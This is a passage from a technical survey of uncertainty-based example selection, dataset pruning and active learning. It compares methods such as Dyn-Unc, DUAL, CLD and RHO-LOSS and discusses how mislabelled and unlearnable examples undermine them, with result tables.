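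For logistic regression, Chang and colleagues show that the variance of the predicted probability is roughly *p*²(1 − *p*)² times a term for how uncertain the parameters are in the direction of the input. The score therefore has some of BALD's advantage, since it shrinks as labels reduce the uncertainty in the parameters. The method needs the burn-in because it uses checkpoints from late in training to stand in for the plausible models.

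The table gives their test error rates for different weightings:

| Examples that count more | MNIST | MNIST, 10% of labels randomised | CIFAR-100, 27-layer network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54% | 0.81% | 34.04% |
| Hard | 0.48% | 0.92% | 34.55% |
| Easy | 0.56% | 0.72% | 33.65% |
| Variable | 0.48% | 0.61% | 33.69% |
| Near the boundary on average | 0.48% | 0.63% | 33.64% |

Emphasising hard examples helped on clean MNIST but hurt on the noisy version, while emphasising variability helped on both. The simpler score did about as well, so most of the gain may come from closeness to the boundary. The comparison uses the best error rate over all epochs of each run, which makes every method look slightly better than it would in use.

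The method failed when a network reached 100% training accuracy within a few epochs, because the examples whose predictions still varied were often outliers. Chang and colleagues had to use smaller networks on three text datasets to avoid this.

#### A short history of predicted labels

Active Bias keeps the whole prediction history, so an example whose predictions fluctuated early in training can look uncertain long after they have settled. In *Carpe Diem, Seize the Samples Uncertain "at the Moment"*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) keep only the last ten predicted classes for each example. Their score is the entropy of the class frequencies in that list, divided by the logarithm of the number of classes.

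With ten classes, an image predicted as "cat" five times and "dog" five times scores ln 2/ln 10, or 0.30. Ten identical predictions score 0, whether they are right or wrong, because the score ignores the recorded label. At first, the chance of drawing an example is roughly proportional to 100 raised to the power of its score, so the cat-or-dog image is four times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0. With a hundred classes, the same history scores half as much, and the image is only twice as likely to be drawn. The difference shrinks during training until every example is equally likely.

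In their tests, the longer history of Active Bias was often a handicap. The table shows test error with DenseNet networks:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Indoor scenes (fine-tuning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random batches | 7.33% | 27.95% | 28.85% |
| Active Bias | 7.07% | 27.87% | 30.46% |
| Last ten labels | 6.60% | 27.05% | 28.02% |

On the indoor scenes, the short history also matched the best result of random batches in 25% less time. Song and colleagues tried windows of 5, 10 and 15 and found 10 was almost always best. They chose the window size by test error on the two CIFAR datasets, which favours their method there, so the fine-tuning results are a fairer test.

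### Pruning by variation

He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, apply the same idea to removing data permanently. Their score, Dyn-Unc, comes from one full training run:

1. After each epoch, record the probability of each example's recorded label.
2. Take the standard deviation over each window of ten consecutive epochs.
3. Average these standard deviations over the whole run.
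4. Keep the examples with the highest averages.

The windows distinguish repeated swings from a single change. Suppose an example's probability jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through 200 epochs and stays there. Its standard deviation over the whole run is 0.50, more than twice that of the trader headline. But only nine of the 191 windows include the jump, so its Dyn-Unc score is 0.02. If the trader headline kept repeating the five values above, its score would be about 0.20.

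On ImageNet-1K, He and colleagues trained Swin-T, a small vision transformer, for 300 epochs and used Dyn-Unc to remove 25% of the images. A new network trained on the rest reached 79.54% accuracy, against 79.58% with all the data. The removed images included many easy ones and many with steadily low probabilities, several of which looked mislabelled. One showed a cowboy boot but was labelled "buckle", for a small buckle on the boot.

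#### Variation in how predictions change

*Spanning Training Progress* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures how unevenly an example contributes to training. Comparing each example's gradient with the total gradient at every epoch would take too much computation. The paper instead uses the change in the example's loss over an epoch, which approximates this comparison because the training step follows the total gradient.

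They then replace the change in loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*′ₖ ln(*p*′ₖ/*p*ₖ), where *p* and *p*′ are the predicted probabilities before and after the epoch. The divergence also reflects changes among classes other than the recorded label. If the recorded label is the first class and the probabilities go from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the loss doesn't change but the divergence is 0.64.

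Their method, Temporal Dual-Depth Scoring (TDDS), measures how much these changes vary within each window and combines the results in a moving average. The formula as written gives the newest window 90% of the weight at the recommended setting, so despite the title, the score mostly reflects the last few epochs before scoring stops.

When to stop therefore matters a great deal. For CIFAR-100, the best settings were as follows:

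| Data removed | Epochs of scoring | Window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | 70 | 10 |
| 70% | 60 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 |

Finding these settings means pruning and retraining many times, which takes far more computation than the scoring. TDDS also weights the kept examples by their scores when it trains on them. This weighting added 6.55 percentage points at 90% pruning, so part of TDDS's advantage comes from how it trains on the subset rather than from which examples it keeps.

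### Scoring before training ends

Dyn-Unc does poorly if scoring stops early. Easy examples go through their uncertain phase first and then settle, while harder ones still score near zero. Scoring early therefore selects examples that will soon be easy.

Cho, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, correct for this with a score called DUAL, which multiplies each window's standard deviation by 1 minus its average probability. Suppose that at epoch 30, an easy example has an average probability of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.20, while a harder one has 0.2 and 0.12. Dyn-Unc ranks the easy example higher, but DUAL ranks the harder one higher, at 0.096 against 0.06. For a linear classifier with two examples, one near the boundary and one far away, Cho and colleagues prove that DUAL starts to rank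 the near example higher sooner than variability alone does.

The extra factor weakens the protection against wrong labels. In the earlier table, DUAL would still rank the trader headline first (0.10), but it would rank the mislabelled headline (0.012) above the correctly labelled one (0.0005). Stopping early helps, because the network has not yet memorised many wrong labels. When Cho and colleagues randomised 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels and pruned 10% of the data, nearly everything DUAL removed was mislabelled.

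For heavy pruning, they add "Beta sampling", which draws examples at random instead of taking the top scores. The chance of drawing an example depends on its DUAL score and its average probability, and the sampling favors easier examples as the pruning ratio rises.

#### Accuracy at the same pruning ratios

Cho and colleagues tested all these pruning methods in the same set-up, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet-1K. Training on all the data gave accuracies of 78.9% and 73.1%, respectively.

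| Method | CIFAR-100, 30% removed | 50% | 90% | ImageNet-1K, 30% removed | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 75.2% | 71.7% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| EL2N | 77.1% | 69.0% | 8.9% | 72.2% | 67.2% | 12.9% |
| Dyn-Unc | 77.7% | 74.2% | 34.6% | 70.9% | 68.3% | 49.0% |
| TDDS | 75.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% | 70.5% | 66.8% | 46.0% |
| DUAL | 77.4% | 74.6% | 34.4% | 72.8% | 71.5% | 53.1% |
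| DUAL with Beta sampling | 77.9% | 74.7% | 54.5% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 60.0% |

Variability is clearly better than EL2N once pruning reaches 50%. At 90% pruning on CIFAR-100, though, both Dyn-Unc and plain DUAL score more than ten points below random selection.

Beta sampling closes the gap for almost any score. On CIFAR-100 at 90% pruning, it raises EL2N's accuracy from 8.9% to 54.0%, within a point of DUAL's. It reaches 51.8% even when using only the average probability, with no other score. At extreme pruning rates, including enough easy examples matters much more than how a method measures uncertainty.

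Dyn-Unc lost to random selection at every pruning ratio on ImageNet, although in Zhang and colleagues' earlier comparison with Swin-T it reached 77.6% accuracy at 50% pruning, against 74.5% for random selection. Cho and colleagues attribute the loss to shorter training, 90 epochs instead of 300, but the architecture also differs, so the cause is uncertain.

Published figures for the same method can also differ widely. At 90% pruning with ResNet-18, the two groups report:

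| Method | CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Cho and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Cho and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 83.8% | 83.7% | 46.7% | 45.1% |
| Dyn-Unc | 37.1% | 59.7% | 15.2% | 34.6% |
| TDDS | 85.5% | 82.5% | 54.5% | 47.9% |

They nearly agree on random selection, so the training set-ups are similar. Results for the scored methods differ widely, and each group's own method does best in its own table. A lead of a few points at extreme pruning is therefore weak evidence unless an independent group reproduces it.

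#### The cost of the scoring run

Dyn-Unc needs a complete training run before it removes any data. If it then prunes 25% of the data, each later run uses a quarter less computation, so training four more models saves as much computation as the scoring run used.

DUAL stops scoring at epoch 30 of 200 on the CIFAR datasets, which is 15% of a full run. With half of CIFAR-10 removed, scoring and training together take about 65% of the computation of ordinary training, so DUAL saves computation even if only one model is trained. Accuracy falls from 95.3% to 95.2%.

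On ImageNet, scoring takes 60 of the 90 epochs in a full training run. Removing 30% of the data keeps full accuracy, but scoring and then training on the remaining 70% takes 0.67 + 0.70 = 1.37 times the compute of a full run. This saves compute only for someone who trains several models on the same subset.

Cho and colleagues found that changing the length of DUAL's window had little effect, but that stopping the scoring much later lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 because the score then favoured too many difficult examples.

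### Comparing an example's history with held-out data

Variability shows that an example is unsettled, but not whether learning it would help with new data. Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025), in *Coresets from Trajectories*, address this with Correlation of Loss Differences (CLD). They set aside part of the training data and record how its average loss in each class changes from one epoch to the next. An example's score is the correlation between these changes and the changes in its own loss. The method keeps the highest-scoring examples in each class.

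| Example | Loss at five checkpoints | CLD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out average | 2.3, 1.6, 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 | – |
| Typical | 2.2, 1.4, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Very easy | 0.23, 0.16, 0.10, 0.09, 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Mislabelled | 2.3, 2.9, 3.4, 3.4, 3.1 | −0.83 |

The score depends on when the loss changes, not on how much, so a very easy example scores as high as a typical one. CLD is therefore hardly uncertainty sampling. It selects examples that behave like the rest of their class, which should help most when the subset is very small.

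Nagaraj and colleagues tested subsets as small as 0.2% of CIFAR-100 and 0.1% of ImageNet-1K with ResNet-18. DUAL was among the strongest alternatives to CLD but fell behind it at very small sizes. On larger CIFAR-100 subsets, DUAL and some other methods beat CLD by less than a point. Four other networks trained on ImageNet subsets chosen using ResNet-18 scored within one point of their results on subsets chosen using those networks themselves.

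CLD can stop early too. On ImageNet, scores from the first 30 or 45 of 90 epochs gave nearly the same accuracy as scores from all of them. Nagaraj and colleagues also claim the lowest computation and storage among strong methods, but their own cost formulas do not support this. CLD stores a loss for every example at every epoch, or about 115 million numbers for 90 epochs of ImageNet. A ten-epoch window needs about 13 million. (Running sums could reduce CLD's storage to a few numbers per example.)

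They prove that training on examples with scores close to 1 has nearly the same convergence bound as training on all the data, provided the held-out gradient is close to the true one. They also conclude that high scores are necessary for a good subset, but this doesn't follow from an upper bound, since a subset with low scores might still train well.

*Beyond Loss Values*, a 2026 paper, applies loss-trajectory alignment to pruning that continues during training. Any such method depends on the choice of held-out data. When Nagaraj and colleagues filled the held-out set with atypical CIFAR-100 images, some of them probably mislabelled, accuracy fell at every subset size. A held-out set of only the most typical images did better, but a set with the same mix of typical and unusual images as its source data was the most reliable.

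## Mislabelled, ambiguous and unlearnable examples

Mislabelled images in a held-out set distort evaluation scores, but they do more damage in training data when the selection method favours them. An example with a high uncertainty score may be useful for training, but it may also be mislabelled, fit more than one label, or be impossible for the model to get right.

The original headline classifier can show all three cases. A new headline, "Bond king leaves Pimco", contains no money or court words. A reader who knows that Pimco is an investment firm would file it under "financial", but the classifier gives it the same probability as every other headline with no such words, and no number of labels will let it tell them apart.

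| Headline | Recorded label | Problem | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge denies bond to suspect | financial | wrong label | **3.05** | 0.19 |
| Judge opens trial of bank's bond trader | either | ambiguous | 0.69 | **0.69** |
| Bond king leaves Pimco | financial | beyond the model's reach | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| Bank holds savings bond rate | financial | none | 0.03 | 0.13 |

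Cross-entropy ranks all three problem headlines far above the ordinary one, with the mislabelled headline first. Entropy ranks the mislabelled headline low but still ranks the other two high. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) notes that mislabelled examples and correctly labelled but ambiguous ones can both have a high EL2N score, so the score alone cannot separate them.

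### Wrong labels and high loss

Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning, and not yet learned*, randomly changed 10% of the labels in three image datasets. At each step they drew a large random batch and trained only on its highest-loss examples, the vast majority of which were mislabelled.

A small noise rate is enough to fill the training batches. In the full version of the work, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, usually trained on 32 images out of every 320. With 10% label noise, about 32 of the 320 have wrong labels, so a score that ranked every wrong label highest would leave room for nothing else. The table gives their final test accuracies:

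| Images used for training | CIFAR-10 | With 10% noise | CIFAR-100 | With 10% noise | CINIC-10 | With 10% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 87% | 85% | 54% | 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Highest loss | 90% | 28% | 42% | 4% | 36% | 16% |
| Longest gradient | 61% | 23% | 42% | 4% | 50% | 16% |
| Drawn by gradient length, with importance weights | 89% | 84% | 55% | 48% | 82% | 79% |

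Training on the highest-loss images did much worse than training on random ones even on clean CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, so wrong labels are only part of the problem. On CIFAR-10, though, wrong labels took this selection rule from slightly better than random to useless. Importance weighting prevented most of the damage because it restores the original training loss, in which a mislabelled image counts no more than any other.

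Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, calculate how often sampling by score picks mislabelled examples. If a method draws examples in proportion to their scores, the share of draws that are mislabelled is the mislabelled share of the data, multiplied by the average score of the mislabelled examples and divided by the average score of all examples. For example, if 10% of the labels are wrong, and EL2N averages 1.2 for those examples and 0.2 for the rest, the overall average is 0.3, so 10% × 1.2/0.3 = 40% of the draws have wrong labels.

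The effect of pruning on label noise depends on how often a random mislabelled example outranks a random correct one. If the method keeps a fraction α of the data and this happens at least 1 − α(1 − α) of the time, the kept examples are no cleaner than a random subset. When the method keeps a quarter of the data, the threshold is 81%. In the main experimental setting, where 25% of the labels were wrong, mislabelled examples outranked correct ones more often than this under every loss-based score measured, and the subsets these scores kept were 77% to 87% mislabelled.

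With 10% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a network trained on the quarter of the images with the highest EL2N scores reached 27.5% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a random quarter. At most 40% of the high-scoring quarter can have been mislabelled, because only 10% of the whole dataset was. Some of the drop probably comes from the lack of easy images, which also lowers accuracy after heavy pruning by EL2N when the labels are clean.

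Horváth and colleagues propose training a few networks briefly and avoiding the examples that all of them rank among the hardest. Their pruning rule keeps examples whose average difficulty rank is near the middle. It beat random pruning by 3.8 to 11.3 points in every setting with added label noise.

Importance weights can fail too. When Horváth and colleagues gave wrong labels to the 25% of images with the longest gradients, importance sampling drew those images 83% of the time, and the trained network did no better than chance. This is a worst case that ordinary labelling mistakes are unlikely to produce.

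The damage is much milder when a method only skips easy examples now and then, as InfoBatch does. Its gradient correction ensures that high-loss examples get no extra weight on average. *Beyond Loss Values* tested it on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with many wrong labels from human annotators. InfoBatch reached 56.0% accuracy while skipping about half the images, compared with 56.1% for training on all of them. Ranking images by how closely their losses follow those of a clean reference set raised accuracy to 60.7%, but this requires having a clean set.

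### Replacing the loss with entropy

A score that ignores labels should avoid problems caused by them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, tested this on CIFAR-10 after corrupting a quarter or half of the training examples in one of three ways: giving images random labels, applying a fixed shuffle to their pixels, or replacing them with random noise of similar brightness and contrast.

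Their main test used Selective Backprop, a method that computes every example's loss but trains mostly on the high ones. An example's chance of selection is its percentile in recent losses, raised to a power. A power of 1 keeps about half the examples and a power of 2 about a third. The table shows the lowest test error, averaged over five runs:

| Damage to the training data | All examples | Half, by loss | A third, by loss |
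| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Random labels, 25% | 8.5% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Random labels, 50% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 33.7% |
| Shuffled pixels, 25% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Shuffled pixels, 50% | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| Noise images, 25% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Noise images, 50% | 6.7% | 8.5% | 17.9% |

On clean data, Selective Backprop set to keep a third of the examples reached a target error with a third as many training examples and almost no loss of accuracy. At the same setting, it never reached the target in any of the three conditions with damaged images. It over-sampled the damaged images in all three, and keeping a smaller share of the examples did more harm each time.

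Hu and colleagues then selected by entropy instead of loss. With half the labels random, the network reached the target with half as many training examples as ordinary training. Entropy is calculated without the label, so selecting by it does not favour examples for being mislabelled. With half the images replaced by noise, selecting by entropy did slightly worse than selecting by loss. A noise image contains nothing that predicts its label, so a good model spreads its probabilities over the classes, and the image's entropy is high, as its loss is. Selecting by entropy therefore still favours inputs that cannot be classified.

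### Pools with unequal noise

Uncertainty sampling fails in the same way when one part of the pool is much noisier than the rest. Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, built pools in which 80% of the images had unpredictable labels and 20% were ordinary. ("Heteroskedastic" means that the amount of noise varies with the input.) They made the noisy part in three ways:

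- black images, each with a label drawn at random from all the classes
- plain images in 100 different colours, with three possible labels for each colour
- real images from one class, repeated many times with random labels

A ResNet-18 network started with 2,000 labels and chose 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the test accuracies were:

| Selection | No noise | Black images | Coloured images | One class with random labels |
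| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80.1% | 80.4% | 71.5% | 53.9% |
| Least confidence | 77.8% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 30.0% |
| Margin | 79.1% | 79.8% | 53.8% | 38.5% |
| BALD | 78.8% | 84.7% | 69.1% | 43.1% |

In the last column, about 10% of the images chosen by least confidence and 8% of those chosen by margin were clean, compared with 20% of those chosen at random. The labels from the two uncertainty methods mostly confirmed that the noisy images were unpredictable, so uncertainty scores stayed high in the next round.

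In the coloured-image pool, the choice of uncertainty formula affects which images are selected. A model that has learned a colour's three possible labels gives each a probability of about a third. The margin between the top two is then close to zero, which puts these images at or near the top of the ranking. Their least-confidence score is only about 0.67, so a clean image with its probability spread over more classes can outrank them. This may be why least confidence selected 38% clean images and beat random selection, while margin selected 8% and did far worse.

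BALD should avoid irreducible uncertainty, and it did with the black images, where 69% of the examples it selected were clean. Once the model has seen enough identical black images, plausible versions of it agree that the label is random, so the score falls. With varied real images, these versions kept disagreeing, and only 13% of BALD's selections were clean.

These pools are extreme. The noisy images were also few and heavily repeated, which made them easy for methods that look for variety to avoid. A change in training can prevent the failure. In further tests, Khosla and colleagues also trained the network on pool images that it classified confidently, using its own predictions as the labels. Most of these images were clean. The table gives the accuracies for the random-class pool built from CIFAR-10:

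| Selection | Ordinary training, 80% noisy | Extra training, 80% noisy | Extra training, 40% noisy | Extra training, 20% noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 32.1% | 43.1% | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| Least confidence | 27.0% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| Margin | 30.4% | 52.5% | 57.8% | 58.1% |

With the extra training, both uncertainty scores did best relative to random selection in the noisiest pool. There, 88% to 89% of the images they selected were clean, while most of the randomly selected images were noisy. With 20% noisy images, margin was barely ahead of random selection and least confidence was behind it. The margin result at 80% noise varied widely between runs.

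Naturally ambiguous labels are also harmful. On Food-101, a set of food photographs with many debatable labels, Horváth and colleagues found that pruning by loss, gradient or margin scored 4.9 to 8.4 points lower than random pruning. That drop is far smaller than the collapse they saw with plainly wrong labels.

### Groups of examples that a model cannot learn

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture. In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues compared seven selection methods with random selection on this task, using five models and four datasets. The seven were least confidence, entropy, two methods based on dropout (one of them BALD), and three that look for varied examples. Pools ranged from 4,000 to 900,000 questions, and starting sets from 5% to 50% of the pool. No method consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

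They looked for the cause with a "dataset map". To make it, they trained a model on the whole labelled pool and plotted each example by the model's average probability for the correct answer and by how much that probability varied during training. About 25% to 30% of the questions had low values on both, so the model never learned them. The active learning methods selected these questions first and moved on to easier ones only when few were left. Random selection chose them in proportion to their share of the pool.

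Wrong labels were too rare to explain this. Karamcheti and colleagues read 100 of the unlearned questions from each of the two large datasets and found that every one belonged to a recognisable group:

- questions that require reading, such as "What is the first word on the black car?"
- questions that require outside knowledge, such as what a symbol means
- questions that require several steps of reasoning to find the right object
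- underspecified questions, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things

"Mind Your Outliers!" (2021) uses the term "collective outliers" for large groups of similar examples that visual question answering models fail to learn. They are harder to spot than a single odd example because they resemble one another. Some are underspecified questions, which are ambiguous for anybody, while the rest were beyond the models of 2021. Which examples are unlearnable depends on the model as much as on the data. Current models routinely read text in pictures, for example, so questions that require it would no longer be out of reach.

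To test the explanation, Karamcheti and colleagues removed the examples with the lowest product of average probability and variability. After they removed half the pool, the active methods needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less. This is good evidence that the unlearnable questions were a large part of the problem, but their exact share is unclear because removing half the pool also removed many other examples. The procedure can help explain why active learning fails, but it isn't a practical fix because calculating the scores requires a label for every example.

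More labels can even make uncertainty sampling more likely to choose examples from an unlearnable group. Suppose half of all headlines with no money or court words are "financial". The original classifier gives these headlines a 0.27 probability of being "financial", which is an entropy of 0.58. As it trains on more of them, the probability moves towards 0.50 and the entropy towards its maximum of 0.69.

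BALD, which selects examples that plausible models disagree about, only partly avoids this problem. Mindermann and colleagues added white-noise images to a digit dataset until they made up 20% of it. After a warm-up period, about 20% of BALD's selections were white noise, no fewer than random selection would pick. Plausible models disagree about these images because nothing else in the data resembles them, but learning their labels would not help with real digits.

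### Reducible holdout loss

The reply of Mindermann and colleagues was to ask whether a model that has never trained on an example could predict its label. Their score, the reducible holdout loss (RHO-LOSS), is

loss under the current model − loss under a model trained on held-out data.

The second term, the irreducible loss, estimates how much of the loss would remain even after plenty of training on other examples. It is high for a wrong label and for an input unlike anything in the held-out data.

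Suppose two networks that read every word in a headline assign the following probabilities to the recorded labels. The current model has learned only that court words usually go with bail.

| Headline | State | Current model | Loss | Held-out model | Loss | RHO-LOSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge denies bond to suspect | mislabelled "financial" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
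| Bank holds savings bond rate | already learned | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Court ruling clears bond sale | not yet learned | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.80 | 0.22 | **1.49** |
| Judge opens trial of bank's bond trader | ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Bond king leaves Pimco | out of reach | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.11 |

Selecting the examples with the highest loss would pick the mislabelled headline first. RHO-LOSS instead picks the headline that the current model gets wrong but a model trained on held-out data gets right.

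The formula comes from a more direct goal, which is to find the example that would most reduce the loss on the held-out data:

1. Suppose the model learns an example's label. The benefit is the resulting rise in the log probability of the held-out labels.
2. By Bayes' rule, this equals the rise in the log probability of the example's label when the model learns the held-out labels instead. Information between two sets of labels is the same in both directions.
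3. That rise is the current loss on the example minus its loss after further training on the held-out data.

The result is exact for an ideal Bayesian learner. Computing it would require updating the second model after every step, so the practical version trains a small model on the held-out data alone and records its losses once. On handwritten digits with 10% label noise, the scores with all the shortcuts had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the most faithful version that Mindermann and colleagues could compute, so the shortcuts change which examples the method selects.

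With 10% label noise, the practical version still reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 60% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on CINIC-10. These results were within one percentage point of its accuracy on clean labels and above random selection on all three datasets. Both terms are necessary, because training only on the examples with the lowest irreducible loss avoids bad labels but keeps selecting examples the model has already learned. That approach reached only 62% on noisy CIFAR-10.

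The main test used Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs in 14 classes, with labels taken from the web. Averaged over several architectures, RHO-LOSS matched the best accuracy of random selection in 18 times fewer steps. With ResNet-50, its final accuracy was 72%, against 70% for random selection, 65% for selecting by loss and 64% for selecting by gradient length. The label errors in Clothing-1M come from real web data, so the weakness of selecting by loss is not limited to artificial noise.

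#### The cost of the second model

The 18-fold reduction in steps should cut computation by a factor of only about four, because RHO-LOSS scores ten examples for every one it trains on. Computing a loss takes about a third of the computation of a full training step on the same example, so scoring adds about 10/3 of a step to each step, for a total of 4.3, and 18 divided by 4.3 is about four. Mindermann and colleagues measured 2.7 times less computation on Clothing-1M, including the training of the second model. The reduction in training time can be larger, because many machines can score examples in parallel.

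On clean data the method may increase total computation. It reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 39 epochs instead of 79, but each step took 4.3 times as much computation, so the total was about twice as high.

The second model can be small and can be reused for many training runs. On Clothing-1M, one ResNet-18 with 62% accuracy was used to choose the data for 40 runs of five different architectures. When there is no data to spare, two small models can each train on half the training set and score the other half.

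Horváth and colleagues list trusted clean data as a further requirement. The Clothing-1M result suggests that this is too strict, because its second model trained on a tenth of the same noisy training set. Random mistakes in the held-out labels do not help a model predict random mistakes elsewhere. Consistent mistakes would be a problem, because both models would learn them. If a website always filed jackets under "coats", for example, RHO-LOSS would treat that error as worth learning.

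RHO-LOSS can also select fewer examples of rare classes than random selection would. In a version of CIFAR-100 where 20 classes supplied 80% of the images, it selected somewhat fewer images from the other 80 classes. The held-out data contained few examples of those classes, so their irreducible loss was high. This suits a test set with the same imbalance, but it would be a drawback for anyone searching for rare categories, as Lewis and Gale were.

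Grad-Mimic, a later method introduced in *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights* (2025), uses a reference model's weights instead of its losses. The paper reports that Grad-Mimic reached higher test accuracy than RHO-LOSS, whether the reference model was trained on all the data or only on a held-out part.

### Mistakes made after selection

RHO-LOSS needs the label of every candidate, so it cannot work for active learning, where examples are selected before they are labelled. The annotator may then label a selected example wrongly. Balcan and colleagues pointed out that such mistakes are most likely on the examples that uncertainty sampling tends to select.

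This could do harm in two ways. Uncertainty sampling might collect more wrong labels than random selection, or a wrong label near the boundary might do more damage than one elsewhere. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested both on three two-class datasets of numerical measurements:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 569 | 30 | malignant or benign tumour |
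| Banknote Authentication | 1,372 | 4 | genuine or forged note |
| MAGIC Gamma Telescope | 19,020 | 10 | gamma ray or background event |

The classifier was a logistic regression. Each run began with 20 correctly labelled examples and added more in batches of five up to 120, chosen either at random or by smallest margin. Uy repeated this with 100 random seeds. For each seed, the two methods used the same test set, starting set and pattern of labelling errors, so they differed only in the examples they chose.

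The average error rate ranged from 0 to 30% in nine steps. In one version, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the chance rose near the boundary of a separate model, a random forest, but stayed below 45%. For example, if the average error rate were 10% and the average difficulty were 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the easiest examples would have a 2% chance of a wrong label and those on the boundary a 42% chance.

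#### Accuracy with clean and noisy labels

Uy's main measure was balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, averaged over the learning curve. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.77 percentage points on the tumours, 1.45 on the banknotes and 1.09 on the telescope data. All three gains were statistically significant.

The gains were largest with few labels. In a longer run on the tumour data, the lead peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.27 with 400. By then each method had labelled almost 90% of the same pool, so their training sets were largely the same.

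Noisy labels shrank uncertainty sampling's average advantage in some conditions, but the advantage never turned negative on any dataset, even at a 30% error rate. On the tumour data, errors concentrated near the boundary reduced the advantage by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than evenly spread errors did at the six error rates from 2.5% to 20%. The other two datasets showed no significant difference between the two kinds of error at any rate. Uncertainty sampling came closest to failing on the tumour data at 30% noise, where it was 0.24 points behind at the last checkpoint, well within the margin of error.

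To separate the number of wrong labels from their location, Uy ran uncertainty sampling again with evenly spread errors, at a rate matching the share of wrong labels the method had collected near the boundary. If location mattered in itself, the boundary errors should still have done more damage, but they did not do significantly more on any dataset. On the telescope data they did less damage at two error rates, by 1.38 and 1.89 points. This counts against the idea that a wrong label near the boundary is always worse, though location may still matter, since the rates were matched only on average and only at the final budget.

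#### A better classifier with a worse ranking

On the telescope data with 120 clean labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.12 points but lowered average precision by 2.21 points. Balanced accuracy depends only on the predicted classes, while average precision measures how well the model ranks gamma rays above background events at all thresholds.

The loss was larger at the thresholds astronomers care about, because accepting a background event is worse for them than missing a gamma ray. When 1% of the background was accepted, uncertainty sampling lowered the share of gamma rays detected by 3.20 points compared with random selection. At 10%, it lowered the share by 9.23 points.

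Uy did not test why, but model misspecification, discussed earlier, is one possible explanation. The strictest thresholds lie far from the decision boundary, where uncertainty sampling requests few labels. If a logistic model cannot fit the data everywhere, one that fits well near the boundary may rank the confident examples badly.

### Why the tabular results are milder

Uy's uncertainty sampling tolerated 30% label noise, while selecting images by loss failed at 10%. Much of the difference is that the margin, unlike loss, is computed without the label. An example therefore can't be selected because its label is wrong, although the selected examples may still come from regions where wrong labels are common. The entropy version of Selective Backprop also tolerated random labels, even in a deep network.

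That does not explain the failures on house numbers and visual questions, where the selectors did not see the labels either. In those pools, the model could learn little from the most uncertain examples. When Khosla and colleagues assigned labels at random among ten classes, the correct label was no more likely than any other, so collecting more labels could not reveal it. In Uy's data, the true label was always more likely than the false one, so several labels from the same region would still indicate the true one.

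The amount of bad data also matters. A selector that requests 100 labels can use all of them on an unlearnable group if that group makes up 25% to 80% of a large pool. None of Uy's datasets had such a group added, and each run began with 20 correct labels to place the first boundary. The classifier was also a logistic regression with 5 to 31 parameters and a penalty on large parameter values, so it could not memorise individual wrong labels as a deep network can.

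These explanations are partly guesswork, because no experiment has varied the model, the score and the type of noise together. How the network is trained also matters. With the extra training on pool images the model was confident about, least confidence and margin beat random selection in all of Khosla and colleagues' pools with 80% noise, even though the model was a deep network and the data were images.

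## When random or diverse selection does better

Uncertainty sampling can do worse than random selection even when every label is correct and the model can learn every example. This happens mostly when there are few labels, when there are fewer labels than input features, or when a batch contains several versions of the same example.

### Unreliable scores from few labels

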